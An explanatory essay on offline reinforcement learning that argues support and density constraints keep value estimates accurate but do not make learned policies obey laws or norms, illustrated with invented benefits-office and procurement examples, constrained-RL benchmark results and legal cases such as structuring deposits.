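# Why staying within the support of historical behaviour does not guarantee norm-compliant policies

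## What does it mean to keep a learned policy within historical behaviour?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from records of past decisions by people or other programs. The program tries nothing out while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes what follows and adjusts, often over millions of attempts. A hospital or a welfare office cannot let a program learn this way, but it does have records of past decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, uses medicine as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but treatment histories already show which interventions physicians chose.

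Many offline methods also restrict the program to actions in the records, or to actions close to them. Engineers introduced this restriction to make the program's predictions more accurate. It was not meant to guarantee good conduct, though it can look like it does, because a program confined to what officials have done before seems unlikely to do anything an official would not.

### Records, rewards and policies

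Suppose a benefits office wants software to do part of its case officers' work. (The office and its figures are invented.) The *state* is everything an officer can see when making a decision: the claimant's income and household, the documents on file, and how long the claim has waited. The *action* is what the officer does next, such as approving the claim, asking for a document, calling in the fraud team or refusing the claim. Each action leads to a new state, which is the starting point for the next decision. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one claim.

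The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Suppose the office awards ten points for every claim it settles and deducts one for every week a claim stays open. This is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that captures only part of what people want from a benefits office. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

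Each entry in the records holds a state, the action an officer took, the reward and the next state. The theory treats these entries as samples from one *behaviour policy*, written π_β. This policy is a mixture of the habits of thirty officers, some strict and some lenient, whose files may first have passed through an old automatic filter. If the officers asked for another document in 70 out of 100 files of a certain kind, π_β gives that action a probability of about 0.7. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* that engineers often do not know what went into the mixture.

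A program could simply copy the officers, which is called behaviour cloning. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the recorded decisions, so the program must at some point act differently from the officers. As Levine and colleagues stress, it therefore has to answer "what if" questions about what would have happened if an officer had acted otherwise.

### How extrapolation error arises

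Most methods answer such questions through a value estimate, Q(s, a), which stands for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Nobody can read this number off the files, because much of the reward arrives later. Q-learning, the standard technique, builds it up one step at a time. For every recorded step it computes a target,

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

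where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. A neural network then shifts its estimate for the recorded state and action towards the target, and the procedure repeats.

The state, action, reward and next state s′ all come from the files, but a′ is whichever action has the highest estimated value in s′, and perhaps no officer ever took that action there.

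Suppose s′ is a claim that has waited three weeks with one wage slip missing. The officers always asked for the slip again, which has a true value of 5. They never closed such a file as abandoned. Closing it has a true value of only 2, because most of these claimants reapply, but the network extrapolates a value of 9 from other files in which the claimant had moved away and closure scored well. The maximum is therefore 9. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for the week, the target for the preceding step becomes −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 instead of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. One step further back, the same calculation gives 5.39 instead of 2.15. The error thus spreads to the values of actions that officers took every day.

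Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem *extrapolation error*. Maximisation does harm by selecting the overestimates, even if the guesses are not too high on average. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds the build-up of error: the total error at a state and action is at most the new fitting error there plus γ times the largest error among the actions at the next state. The new fitting error tends to be high for actions outside the records because training does not directly minimise it.

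In online learning, the program can correct an overestimate by acting on it. If it closes a few files and the claimants come back, it lowers its estimate of the value of closing files. In offline learning, the program trains only on past records, so it never gets this correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this problem gets with a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, they trained two programs side by side with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them had gathered the data through its own actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In a further experiment, they trained a program on a million recorded steps from an expert. It soon drifted into actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated running robot on expert data and found that its actual returns were negative while its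 value estimates were very large and positive. Adding more samples did not remove the discrepancy.

Fujimoto and colleagues list other causes of poor estimates besides missing data. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a few records give a skewed picture of what an action leads to. Training also gives most weight to the most common entries, so the estimate for a rare action can be poor even when the data include it.

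### Density, support and sample constraints

The obvious remedy is to stop the program from considering actions that the records contain no evidence about. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with what they called batch-constrained learning, and many related methods followed. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by the kind of restriction they impose.

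A *density constraint* keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy by requiring D(π, π_β) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of difference and ε is a small allowance. D is usually the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_β) over the actions the learned policy takes. If officers refused 5 per cent of a certain kind of file, a policy under a tight density constraint must refuse roughly 5 per cent too. If the office's decisions were mediocre overall, the policy's will be as well. Mao and colleagues prove that the learned policy's expected reward can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most an amount proportional to √ε, however good the best recorded decisions were.

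A *support constraint* drops the comparison of probabilities and asks only whether an action was possible at all under the behaviour policy. In its exact form, which Han and colleagues use,

if π_β(a|s) = 0, then π(a|s) = 0.

The actions with π_β(a|s) > 0 make up the *support* in state s. Practical versions replace zero with a threshold, so that the policy may choose only from actions with π_β(a|s) > ε. The data contain almost no evidence about an action that one officer took once in a hundred thousand files, and a threshold removes it. (In a density constraint, ε instead limits a divergence.) According to Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the thresholded version, raising ε makes the value estimates safer but leaves less room to find a good policy.

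A support constraint lets the policy choose freely among actions within the support. In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a penalty that applies to actions outside the support and is flat within it. A decision that officers made in 2 per cent of cases may therefore become the learned policy's decision in every case.

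Under a *sample constraint*, the value target may use only actions that appear in the data for that state. The support is broader because it also includes actions the officers might have taken but happened not to take during the recording period. If officers granted emergency advances of 210 and 215 euros in similar cases, an advance of 212 is probably within the support but not in the sample. Mao and colleagues propose a compromise, a *neighbourhood constraint*, which allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one. It approximates the support without a model of the officers' behaviour. However, distance is a poor guide to permissibility. If the law requires fourteen days' notice, giving thirteen is unlawful even though it is very close to a lawful period.

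Researchers do not always label these constraints the same way. Mao and colleagues list the method of Fujimoto and colleagues as a support constraint, whereas Kumar and colleagues thought it behaved like a density constraint and criticised it as too tight. The logical relationship between the two types is clearer. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a support constraint allows every policy that a KL constraint allows. A finite KL limit rules out any policy that gives weight to an action with π_β = 0, because that policy's KL divergence is infinite. A support constraint also rules out such policies, but it does not restrict how a policy distributes probability among the remaining actions.

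Han and colleagues place these rules on a single scale. In their framework the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α) · π_β^(λ/α), where Q is an action's value, π_β is the past policy, α controls how spread out the choices are and λ controls how strongly past behaviour influences them. Suppose two actions have equal value, but officers took one nine times as often as the other. At λ = α, which is a KL constraint, the learned policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio. At λ = 0, which is the support constraint, it chooses them equally often. As λ rises above α, the policy moves towards imitation.

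Much of the work on support constraints has tried to weaken the pull towards frequent actions. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argued that divergence penalties do not match the definition of support and can fail to exclude unseen actions, and it estimated the behaviour policy's density directly. Gao and colleagues found that this method still favoured frequent actions. In a small grid world they built, the behaviour policy chose the right move less and less often as it neared the goal. A policy trained with a divergence penalty also became less likely to choose the right move there, while the density-based method worked for a while and then failed. Their case for removing the remaining bias is sound as engineering, but how often officers did something is rough evidence of what the office regarded as normal, and a pure support constraint is designed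 to discard that evidence.

### What the constraints guarantee

Mao and colleagues keep the policy within the support because beyond it there is too little evidence to reliably assess how good an action is in terms of reward. Fujimoto and colleagues give theorems that match this reason. They prove that where each action in a given state always has the same result, value estimates are free of extrapolation error exactly when the policy sticks to recorded state-action pairs. They also prove that, if the records are complete trajectories, their constrained version of Q-learning finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy from any recorded starting point.

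The first of these results holds for every reward function. An office could reward its software for paying eligible people promptly or for wearing them down until they give up, and the estimates of the consequences would be exact in both cases.

The corresponding bound from Kumar and colleagues applies when estimates are approximate. It limits the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one using two terms. The first grows as the allowed policies move further from the data, which amplifies fitting errors, and the second grows as the constraint excludes better policies. Both terms concern reward, and neither depends on whether the recorded decisions were lawful.

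A support constraint improves the accuracy of value estimates only up to a point. Where outcomes depend on chance, as they do with claimants, Fujimoto and colleagues note that exact estimates may require infinitely many records. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) found in *LASER* that value estimates can also go wrong inside the support. In their simple navigation task, a policy that respected the constraint drove its agents into a wall and left them there, because it followed estimates that had a false peak. They fixed this by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied. A support constraint therefore only makes value estimates more reliable, by removing one large source of error.

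### Usual conduct and required conduct

In social psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people ought to do. From here on, "norm" alone means an injunctive norm, including legal and professional rules as well as social ones. Records of behaviour are evidence of descriptive norms. They are easily taken as evidence of injunctive norms too because, as Cialdini and colleagues explain, people often do what others approve of. For example, most case officers usually follow most rules.

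But what people do can differ from what they approve of. In one experiment, Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When the garage was clean, 11 per cent dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41 per cent when the researchers had scattered rubbish on the floor beforehand. Among drivers who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, 6 per cent littered in the clean garage and 54 per cent in the littered one. The general disapproval of littering was the same throughout. A behaviour policy fitted to these drivers would give littering a probability of 0.11 in the clean garage and 0.41 in the littered one, so the action would be within the support in both.

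A later field study, *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006), shows the same thing with an outright offence. Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona had been taking more than a ton of fossil wood a month. The researchers put out marked pieces of wood and varied the signs at the start of the paths. Under a sign that told visitors how many others had taken wood, 7.92 per cent of the pieces disappeared, compared with 1.67 per cent under a sign that asked them not to take any. Theft was forbidden throughout, but its rate varied nearly fivefold with the wording, and no sign brought it down to zero. A support constraint without a threshold registers only whether the rate is above zero, so it would not rule out theft under any of the signs.

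Norms can also be in force when the conduct they require is missing from the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) argues against equating norms with recurrent behaviour and cites a study of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people. During a famine, they hunted alone and avoided receiving gifts so that they would not have a duty to share. An observer who logged their actions would have seen little sharing, even though the duty to share explained the pattern.

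The same divergence occurs with public rules. *A new experimental approach to manipulate social identity and social norms*, a recent study of protective behaviour in health crises, describes government mandates such as mask-wearing on public transport as injunctive norms in legal form, and notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic what people did sometimes differed from what they were supposed to do. Travel records from those months would show how many passengers wore masks, but not that the rest were breaking a rule, unless somebody had added that information.

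### The gap between supported and permissible

Suppose a norm governs single acts. In each state, let S be the set of actions supported by the historical data and P the set of permissible actions. The constraint keeps the learned policy inside S, but compliance requires it to stay inside P, so the constraint ensures compliance only if S lies within P in every state the policy can reach. If a supported action in one of those states falls outside P, some policy satisfies the constraint and breaks the norm, and the reward determines whether training finds it. S and P can also have no actions in common. For example, if the law requires an interpreter for certain interviews and no officer ever called one, every policy within the support breaks the law.

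Some norms concern single acts, such as a rule that every refusal must state its reasons. Others concern sequences, such as a rule that the officer must invite the claimant to reply before refusing. If the state records whether the invitation was sent, this rule becomes one about single acts; otherwise, no check on one action at a time can detect a breach. Still other norms concern outcomes, for instance that destitute claimants have money within ten days, or that refusal rates do not differ between ethnic groups without good reason. Whether a policy meets these depends on thousands of decisions taken together and on the people they affect.

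The condition for compliance is therefore stricter. For a norm about sequences, every trajectory that supported actions can form must be proper, including those no officer ever followed. For a norm about outcomes, every policy within the support must lead to acceptable results in the conditions under which it will run.

Historical records can fall short of this condition in three ways. A few of the recorded people may have broken the norm, so their violation is within the support and the policy can adopt it as regular practice. Common actions that are each acceptable on their own may combine into a strategy that nobody used and that the norm forbids. And a familiar action may do harm because the policy takes it in different circumstances, or on a different scale, than people did.

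## What happens when a few of the recorded people broke the norm?

Suppose the benefits office belongs to a national agency with 1,000 officials, each of whom has handled one claim with a document missing. The law gives the claimant four weeks to supply the document, and no official may refuse the claim before then. In 980 files the official waited four weeks and then decided. In the other 20 the official refused on the first day, which was unlawful but quick. As before, a settled claim earns ten points and each week of waiting costs one, so a lawful file earns 6 points and an unlawful one earns 10. (The example ignores discounting.)

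The behaviour policy gives the shortcut a probability of 0.02 and waiting 0.98. Both actions are within the support, so the learned policy can choose either, however rare it was in the records. The learned policy is selected only for reward, and the policy with the highest reward refuses every such claim on the first day. It would do the same if the shortcut were worth 6.01 points, only slightly more than waiting. If the agency uses the software for the next 1,000 files, there will be 1,000 breaches instead of the 20 expected from officials.

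The policy takes the shortcut because it earns more reward. The value estimates are correct, so this is not extrapolation error. Recorded violations probably earn extra reward more often than other rare actions do, because people who break a rule usually gain something by it, such as time, and a proxy reward often measures the same thing.

### How much frequency counts

A density constraint does take account of how rare the shortcut was. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy that results when training maximises value minus α times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy:

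π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α).

For a single decision, Q is the reward. The odds of refusing at once rather than waiting are then (0.02/0.98) · exp(4/α), where 4 is the difference in reward and a smaller α means a weaker penalty.

| Who decides | Probability of the shortcut | Expected breaches in 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| The officials | 2% | 20 |
| KL-penalised policy, α = 2 | 13% | 131 |
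| KL-penalised policy, α = 1 | 53% | 527 |
| KL-penalised policy, α = 0.5 | 98% | 984 |
| Support-constrained policy | 100% | 1,000 |

The shortcut's rarity puts it at a fixed disadvantage. The natural logarithm of 0.98/0.02 is about 3.9, so the shortcut becomes the more likely choice once its reward advantage exceeds 3.9α. At α = 1, an advantage of 4 points is just enough. If only one official in 10,000 had taken the shortcut, the threshold would be about 9.2α, and the same 4 points would exceed it once α fell below about 0.43.

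Xiao and colleagues also derive a support-constrained counterpart that keeps some randomness in the policy but drops the factor π_β(a|s). At α = 2, dropping it raises the probability of the shortcut from 13 to 88 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as α approaches zero.

If the agency deducted more than four points for every unlawful refusal, waiting would score best under any of these constraints. But someone would first have to mark the 20 files as violations, because the state, action, reward and next state don't include that information.

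### Why researchers want rare actions to count

Researchers designed support constraints to ignore frequency so that mediocre data would not limit the policy's performance. Xiao and colleagues tested this in a grid world of four rooms. Implicit Q-learning, a popular method whose estimates depend on how often each action occurs, did poorly when the data was heavily skewed towards bad moves. Their support-based method found the same policy as an idealised algorithm with exact information about which actions the data contained.

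Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued this at greater length in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, using driving as an example. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when joining a motorway, some merge quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. The researchers call such data heteroskedastic because behaviour is uniform in some states and varied in others. They argue that a good algorithm should yield a policy "as good as the best human in each situation", which would make it better overall than any single driver.

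To show why density constraints struggle with such data, Singh and colleagues built a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, nearly all the recorded moves led towards the goal, because a wrong move hit a wall. The rooms had space to wander, and many recorded moves there led nowhere useful. The researchers trained two methods that keep a policy near the recorded distribution, advantage-weighted regression and conservative Q-learning, and tuned each to its best performance. Both policies copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With a weaker constraint, they hit the walls in the hallways. Each method applied the same constraint strength in every state, and no single strength suited both the hallways and the rooms.

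Their alternative, ReDS, adapts the constraint to each state. Alongside the main policy, it trains a second distribution to favour actions that are common in the data but score badly, then lowers the estimated value of those actions. The policy can then move away from common behaviour in the rooms while staying close to it in the hallways. ReDS reached the goal in 80 per cent of attempts. Singh and colleagues also prove that when the policy's distance from past behaviour has to vary widely between states, a density constraint may allow little reliable improvement, even at the best single strength setting.

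ReDS had a smaller advantage in the larger experiments, where a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze. When the randomness of the data varied from place to place, ReDS scored 73 in the medium maze, against 55 for conservative Q-learning and 44 for implicit Q-learning. In the large maze the scores were 53, 42 and 39. When the data favoured certain routes, ReDS scored 74 against conservative Q-learning's 73 in the medium maze, and 45 against 50 in the large one. These results best support relaxing the constraint where the variety in the data is mostly noise.

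The problem for norms is that "best" here means highest in reward. In the maze, wandering was common and scored badly, while the useful move was rare and scored well. The agency's data has the same form, with lawful waiting in place of wandering and the unlawful refusal in place of the useful move, so ReDS would push down the value of waiting too. Where nearly everyone recorded acted the same way, ReDS keeps something close to a density constraint, which gives near-unanimous obedience some weight. That weight shrinks as more people break the rule, because the method cannot distinguish harmless variety from disobedience.

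*Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) deals with datasets in which most trajectories earn little and a few earn a lot. Standard methods perform worse because of the many poor trajectories, so the paper's method samples the good ones more often, and any offline algorithm can then train on the reweighted data. If the high earners are the agency's 20 rule-breakers, the reweighting removes the protection that their rarity gave. Suppose it raises first-day refusals from 2 per cent of the sampled files to half. A KL penalty with α = 2 now measures closeness to the reweighted data, and the probability of the shortcut rises from 13 to 88 per cent, the same as with no frequency factor.

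The more recent *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets in which several behaviour policies pull the learned policy towards an ineffective average. Its method weights each recorded action by how close it is to what the current policy would do, discards actions whose weight falls below a threshold, and steers the policy towards a weighted median of the rest. Because a median resists outliers, a policy that starts near the 980 lawful officials could stay there. But if the search for reward has already moved the policy close to the shortcut, the lawful actions are the distant ones, and the method discards them. The paper reports the best score on five of nine benchmark tasks, all of which measure only reward.

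### Datasets in which violations pay

In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) studied violations that earn more reward than compliance. They work in constrained reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit κ. A *tempting policy* earns more expected reward than π*, the best policy within the limit, so it must exceed the limit. A *conservative policy* has less reward and less cost than π*. A dataset is tempting or conservative if the policy that produced it is.

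The agency's records meet the definition of a tempting dataset, even though 98 per cent of the officials obeyed the law. If each unlawful refusal counts as one violation and none are allowed, π* always waits and receives a reward of 6. The officials as a group averaged slightly more, at 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.08.

The datasets in the experiments were much more lopsided. Yao and colleagues used six simulated tasks in which a ball, a car or a drone either ran in a fixed direction or moved round a circle. In the running tasks, the robot earned reward for speed and incurred a cost when it crossed a boundary or broke a speed limit. In the circle tasks, it earned reward for following the circle and incurred a cost of one for every step beyond a boundary line. The cost limit was 20 per run, and a run lasted between 100 and 300 steps. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) followed the same procedure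 and describe it in *FAWAC*. To make the data tempting, the researchers randomly delete 90 per cent of the runs whose total cost lies between 0 and 30 from the full dataset, which leaves a few safe runs among many unsafe ones.

The tests included two of the best-known methods for keeping a policy near the data, each with an added penalty for cost. BCQ-Lag builds on the batch-constrained method of Fujimoto and colleagues, and BEAR-Lag on the method of Kumar and colleagues. In both, the weight on the penalty rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit. The table gives averages over the six tasks. A reward of 1 roughly matches the best recorded run, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

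| Method | Average reward | Average cost ÷ limit | Range of cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.71 | 2.71 | 1.50–3.48 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.78 | 3.21 | 1.96–5.19 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.65 | 4.38 | 2.84–8.44 |
| OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.89 |
| FAWAC-T | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.12–0.89 |

Behaviour cloning broke the limit in every task because the robots in the data did. So did BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, although both had cost labels and a penalty. BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than behaviour cloning in four of the six tasks, and BEAR-Lag in five. Yao and colleagues attribute the violations to the term that keeps the policy near the data, because it pushes the policy towards unsafe behaviour. Their averages cover only three training runs per task, and some results varied widely. BCQ-Lag's cost in the car-running task was 2.31 with a standard deviation of 3.22, although the failure to meet the limit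 was consistent across tasks.

OASIS and FAWAC-T met the limit in all six tasks. OASIS trains a generative model to produce new runs with high reward and low cost, then trains the policy on them. FAWAC-T stops pursuing reward and imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to less cost. Both depend on cost labels, and both earned less reward than behaviour cloning. When complying reduces reward in this way, a program trained on reward alone will tend to learn the violations.

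Simply giving more weight to the safe runs worked when the dataset covered all kinds of behaviour, but Yao and colleagues found that it failed on tempting data, where too few safe runs were left. Results from Koirala and colleagues also suggest that the scarcity of safe examples matters. They report on the constrained decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost. On the full datasets its average cost was 0.93 times the limit, and on the tempting ones it was 2.44 times. (The comparison is rough because the figure for the full datasets averages over three different limits.)

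A bound in Yao and colleagues helps explain this pattern. It limits the difference in cost between the learned policy and π* using two distances, one between the states in the data and the states π* would visit, and the other between the actions of the learned policy and those of π*. Staying close to the data keeps both distances small only if the data are close to π*. A density constraint therefore gives some protection where most people complied, as it did in the agency at α = 2, but keeps the policy near the violations where most people did not.

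### Records that mix compliance and violation

Work from 2025 and 2026 treats mixed records as normal. *SafeMIL* (2025) assumes a large collection of unlabelled trajectories, including high-reward ones with and without violations. Its example is human driving records that may include people running red lights or driving too close to other cars. The program isn't given the reward or cost of any single step, so it also needs a small set of trajectories that someone has identified as bad.

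Records of failure are useful if the program treats them as failures. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) separates a robot's records into successful runs, which show how to act, and collisions, which mainly show what is dangerous. According to the paper, treating them alike may make the policy too cautious or bias it towards unsafe behaviour. A support constraint does treat them alike. In robot navigation the reward usually corrects this, because crashing also makes it harder to reach the destination. The agency's unlawful refusals do not lower the reward, so the reward does not correct for them.

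Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) write in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that the constraints in standard offline methods "do not imply safety", because those methods do not assume that the data exclude unsafe states. They propose starting from a behaviour policy whose trajectories stay within a safe set, and keeping the learned policy close to it. An engineer can build the behaviour policy from a trusted controller or fit it to records that contain no unsafe states.

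This meets the condition that every supported action must also be permissible, but only by assumption. Somebody has to define the safe set and remove whatever falls outside it. Even then, the guarantee is incomplete. Lim and colleagues note that a policy fitted only to safe records may still give some probability to states outside them, since a statistical model spreads probability beyond its training examples.

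### Would a higher threshold solve the problem?

In the example of the 20 officials, the agency could rule out first-day refusals by raising ε, the threshold below which an action no longer counts as supported. At ε = 0.03, those refusals are no longer supported, and the policy has to wait the four weeks.

The remedy works in this example because violations are rarer than the good conduct the policy needs. Suppose the law also requires an emergency payment when a claimant has no food, and only 10 of 1,000 officials ever made one in such a case. Any threshold high enough to remove a violation that occurs 2 per cent of the time also removes this required payment, which occurs 1 per cent of the time. A threshold can separate good conduct from bad only if, in every state, each violation is rarer than ε and at least one adequate lawful action is more common. The motorway example of Singh and colleagues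 may fail this test. If only a few drivers merge quickly and safely while many merge dangerously, raising the threshold removes the safe merges first.

The frequency of a violation also depends on the group of cases in which the program measures it. The 20 unlawful refusals make up 2 per cent of all 1,000 files. But if they all occurred among 50 files from claimants without a fixed address, the rate within that group would be 40 per cent, and no sensible threshold would exclude the shortcut there. People often break rules in particular circumstances or against particular people, so a violation that is rare across all files can be common within one group.

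Small groups also cause a statistical problem. Suppose the true rate of unlawful refusal is 2 per cent in every kind of file, and the records hold 50 files of one kind. The chance that at least two of the 50 contain the violation is about 26 per cent, and two violations are enough to exceed a threshold of 3 per cent. Across many groups of this size, the shortcut would therefore pass the threshold by chance in about a quarter of them. The problem is acute in driving data. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a study of driving models, lists the rarity of events governed by traffic rules as a problem for learning from logs. It adds that a recorded path does not by itself identify the traffic light or stop line that made the driver's action correct.

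The threshold fails most clearly when most people commit the violation. At a demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. InsideEVs reports that he was citing data Tesla had analysed. *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign* (Nedelea, 2022) notes that failing to stop is illegal in the United States and mentions an earlier Tesla recall over the behaviour. Tesla's figure must depend on how strictly one defines a stop, but even if the true rate were several times higher, the lawful action would still be rare.

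If we take the figure of 0.005 for full stops as it stands, a threshold of 0.01 excludes them from the support but keeps slowing down without stopping. Every policy that satisfies the constraint then breaks the law at stop signs, whatever the reward. Without the threshold, the policy could still have stopped if the reward favoured it. A KL penalty has a similar but milder effect. Because full stops are rare, stopping becomes the likelier choice only if its reward advantage exceeds about 5.3α, and a reward for short journey times favours rolling through.

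According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that Tesla had specially trained its system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. During the demonstration, the car still slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. Tesla's system learns largely by imitation, so this example does not test a support constraint. It does show a developer finding that a system would learn the wrong behaviour from human records, and adding the rule from outside those records.

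Speed limits are a less clear-cut case. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. Tesla asks for an exemption so that the car can sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. As evidence, the company examined 708 randomly chosen European driving samples in which the system had exceeded the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it.

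A threshold on how often a behaviour occurs measures conformity to what drivers usually do, as does a comparison with other cars. The threshold would therefore allow speeding on any road where enough people speed, whether or not a regulator had granted an exemption. A regulator might grant one, because there is a reasonable argument that keeping pace with traffic is safer than driving much more slowly than everyone else.

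## How can common actions combine into a strategy nobody has used?

In the cases so far, somebody in the records had already committed the violation. A policy can also commit a violation that nobody in the records committed, by joining parts of different people's lawful conduct. This is called *stitching*, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines as combining segments of different trajectories into new ones that were not in the original dataset. Stitching is one of the main attractions of offline reinforcement learning because it lets a program do better than any single person in the records.

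Suppose a company sells career-planning software to procurement officials and has trained it on the careers of 200 former officials. The law forbids an official who awarded a contract to a firm from taking a job there within two years, and all 200 obeyed it. Half of them awarded a contract to the same engineering firm, then left office and retired. The other half never dealt with that firm in office and joined it as soon as they left. Once an official leaves, the records give his or her state only as "has left office", whatever he or she did before.

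The reward measures what the official gains. Awarding the contract earns 2 points because it closes a long-running tender, and other work earns 1. Leaving earns nothing, retiring earns 1 and a job at the firm earns 8. Each career in the first group therefore totals 3 points, and each in the second totals 9.

### How the value update joins two careers

The program applies the Q-learning target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. All estimates start at zero, and each pass through the records uses the estimates from the previous pass.

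| Recorded step | Reward | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In office: award the contract | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| In office: do other work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Contract awarded: leave | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Other work done: leave | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Has left office: retire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has left office: join the firm | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After the first pass, every estimate equals the immediate reward for that step. In the second pass, the target for leaving after an award is 0 plus the higher of the two values in "has left office", which are 1 for retiring and 8 for joining the firm. That 8 comes entirely from the careers of officials who had nothing to do with the contract. In the third pass, the 8 is added to the reward of 2 for awarding the contract, which makes the award worth 10, against 9 for other work. Further passes change nothing. The resulting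 policy is for officials to award the contract, leave office and join the firm, a sequence that breaks the law and earns more than any recorded career.

*Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) describes the general mechanism. When a trajectory that ends badly passes through a state that also occurs in one that ends well, the value update credits the early part of the first with the success of the second. The resulting behaviour follows the first trajectory to the shared state and then continues along the second, a sequence that is new even though every state in it appears in the data.

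An official who took the advice would collect exactly 10 points under this reward, so the estimates in the table are correct. The policy satisfies even a sample constraint, since all three of its steps appear in the data.

Closer imitation would not prevent the violation either. Half the officials awarded the contract, and half of those in "has left office" joined the firm, so π_β gives each of these actions a probability of 0.5. A program that copied π_β perfectly and ignored reward would produce the unlawful career 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time, although none of the 200 officials had that career. This happens because π_β averages two groups of officials who differed in a way the state does not record.

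Singh and colleagues aim to match the best human in each situation. This encourages such combinations, because the best human may differ from one situation to the next. The official who gained most in office and the one who gained most afterwards had both obeyed the law.

### The probability of a whole sequence

Over a longer series of decisions, a policy can depart much further from anything in the records. Take a strategy of twenty steps, each of which people took 30 per cent of the time in the state concerned. Under past behaviour, the whole sequence has a probability of

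0.3²⁰ ≈ 0.000000000035,

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. If the records held a million trajectories, the chance that even one of them contained this sequence would be about 1 in 29,000. The learned policy may nevertheless follow it every time.

A per-step constraint permits a strategy nobody has used because it compares π(a|s) with π_β(a|s) in one state at a time. Each of the strategy's twenty actions has a probability of 0.3 under π_β, so each passes, and the constraint never multiplies these probabilities together. Raising the threshold ε removed the unlawful refusals of the 20 officials, but it has no effect here until ε reaches 0.3. A threshold that high would rule out every action in a state where people chose evenly among four actions, since each would have a probability of 0.25.

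But rarity alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing. If people had three common actions at each of the twenty steps, they could form 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences. A million records could cover at most 0.03 per cent of them. So nearly every strategy the constraint permits is one nobody has used, and most of these may be harmless. A rule against unused sequences would also forbid the improvements people want from offline learning.

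### A law about sequences of deposits

Some laws apply specifically to how acts combine. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and some customers try to avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this practice, called structuring, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the offender was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

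According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, a person can structure transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions. The deposits need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day, so a bank that checks each deposit separately against that limit will find nothing wrong.

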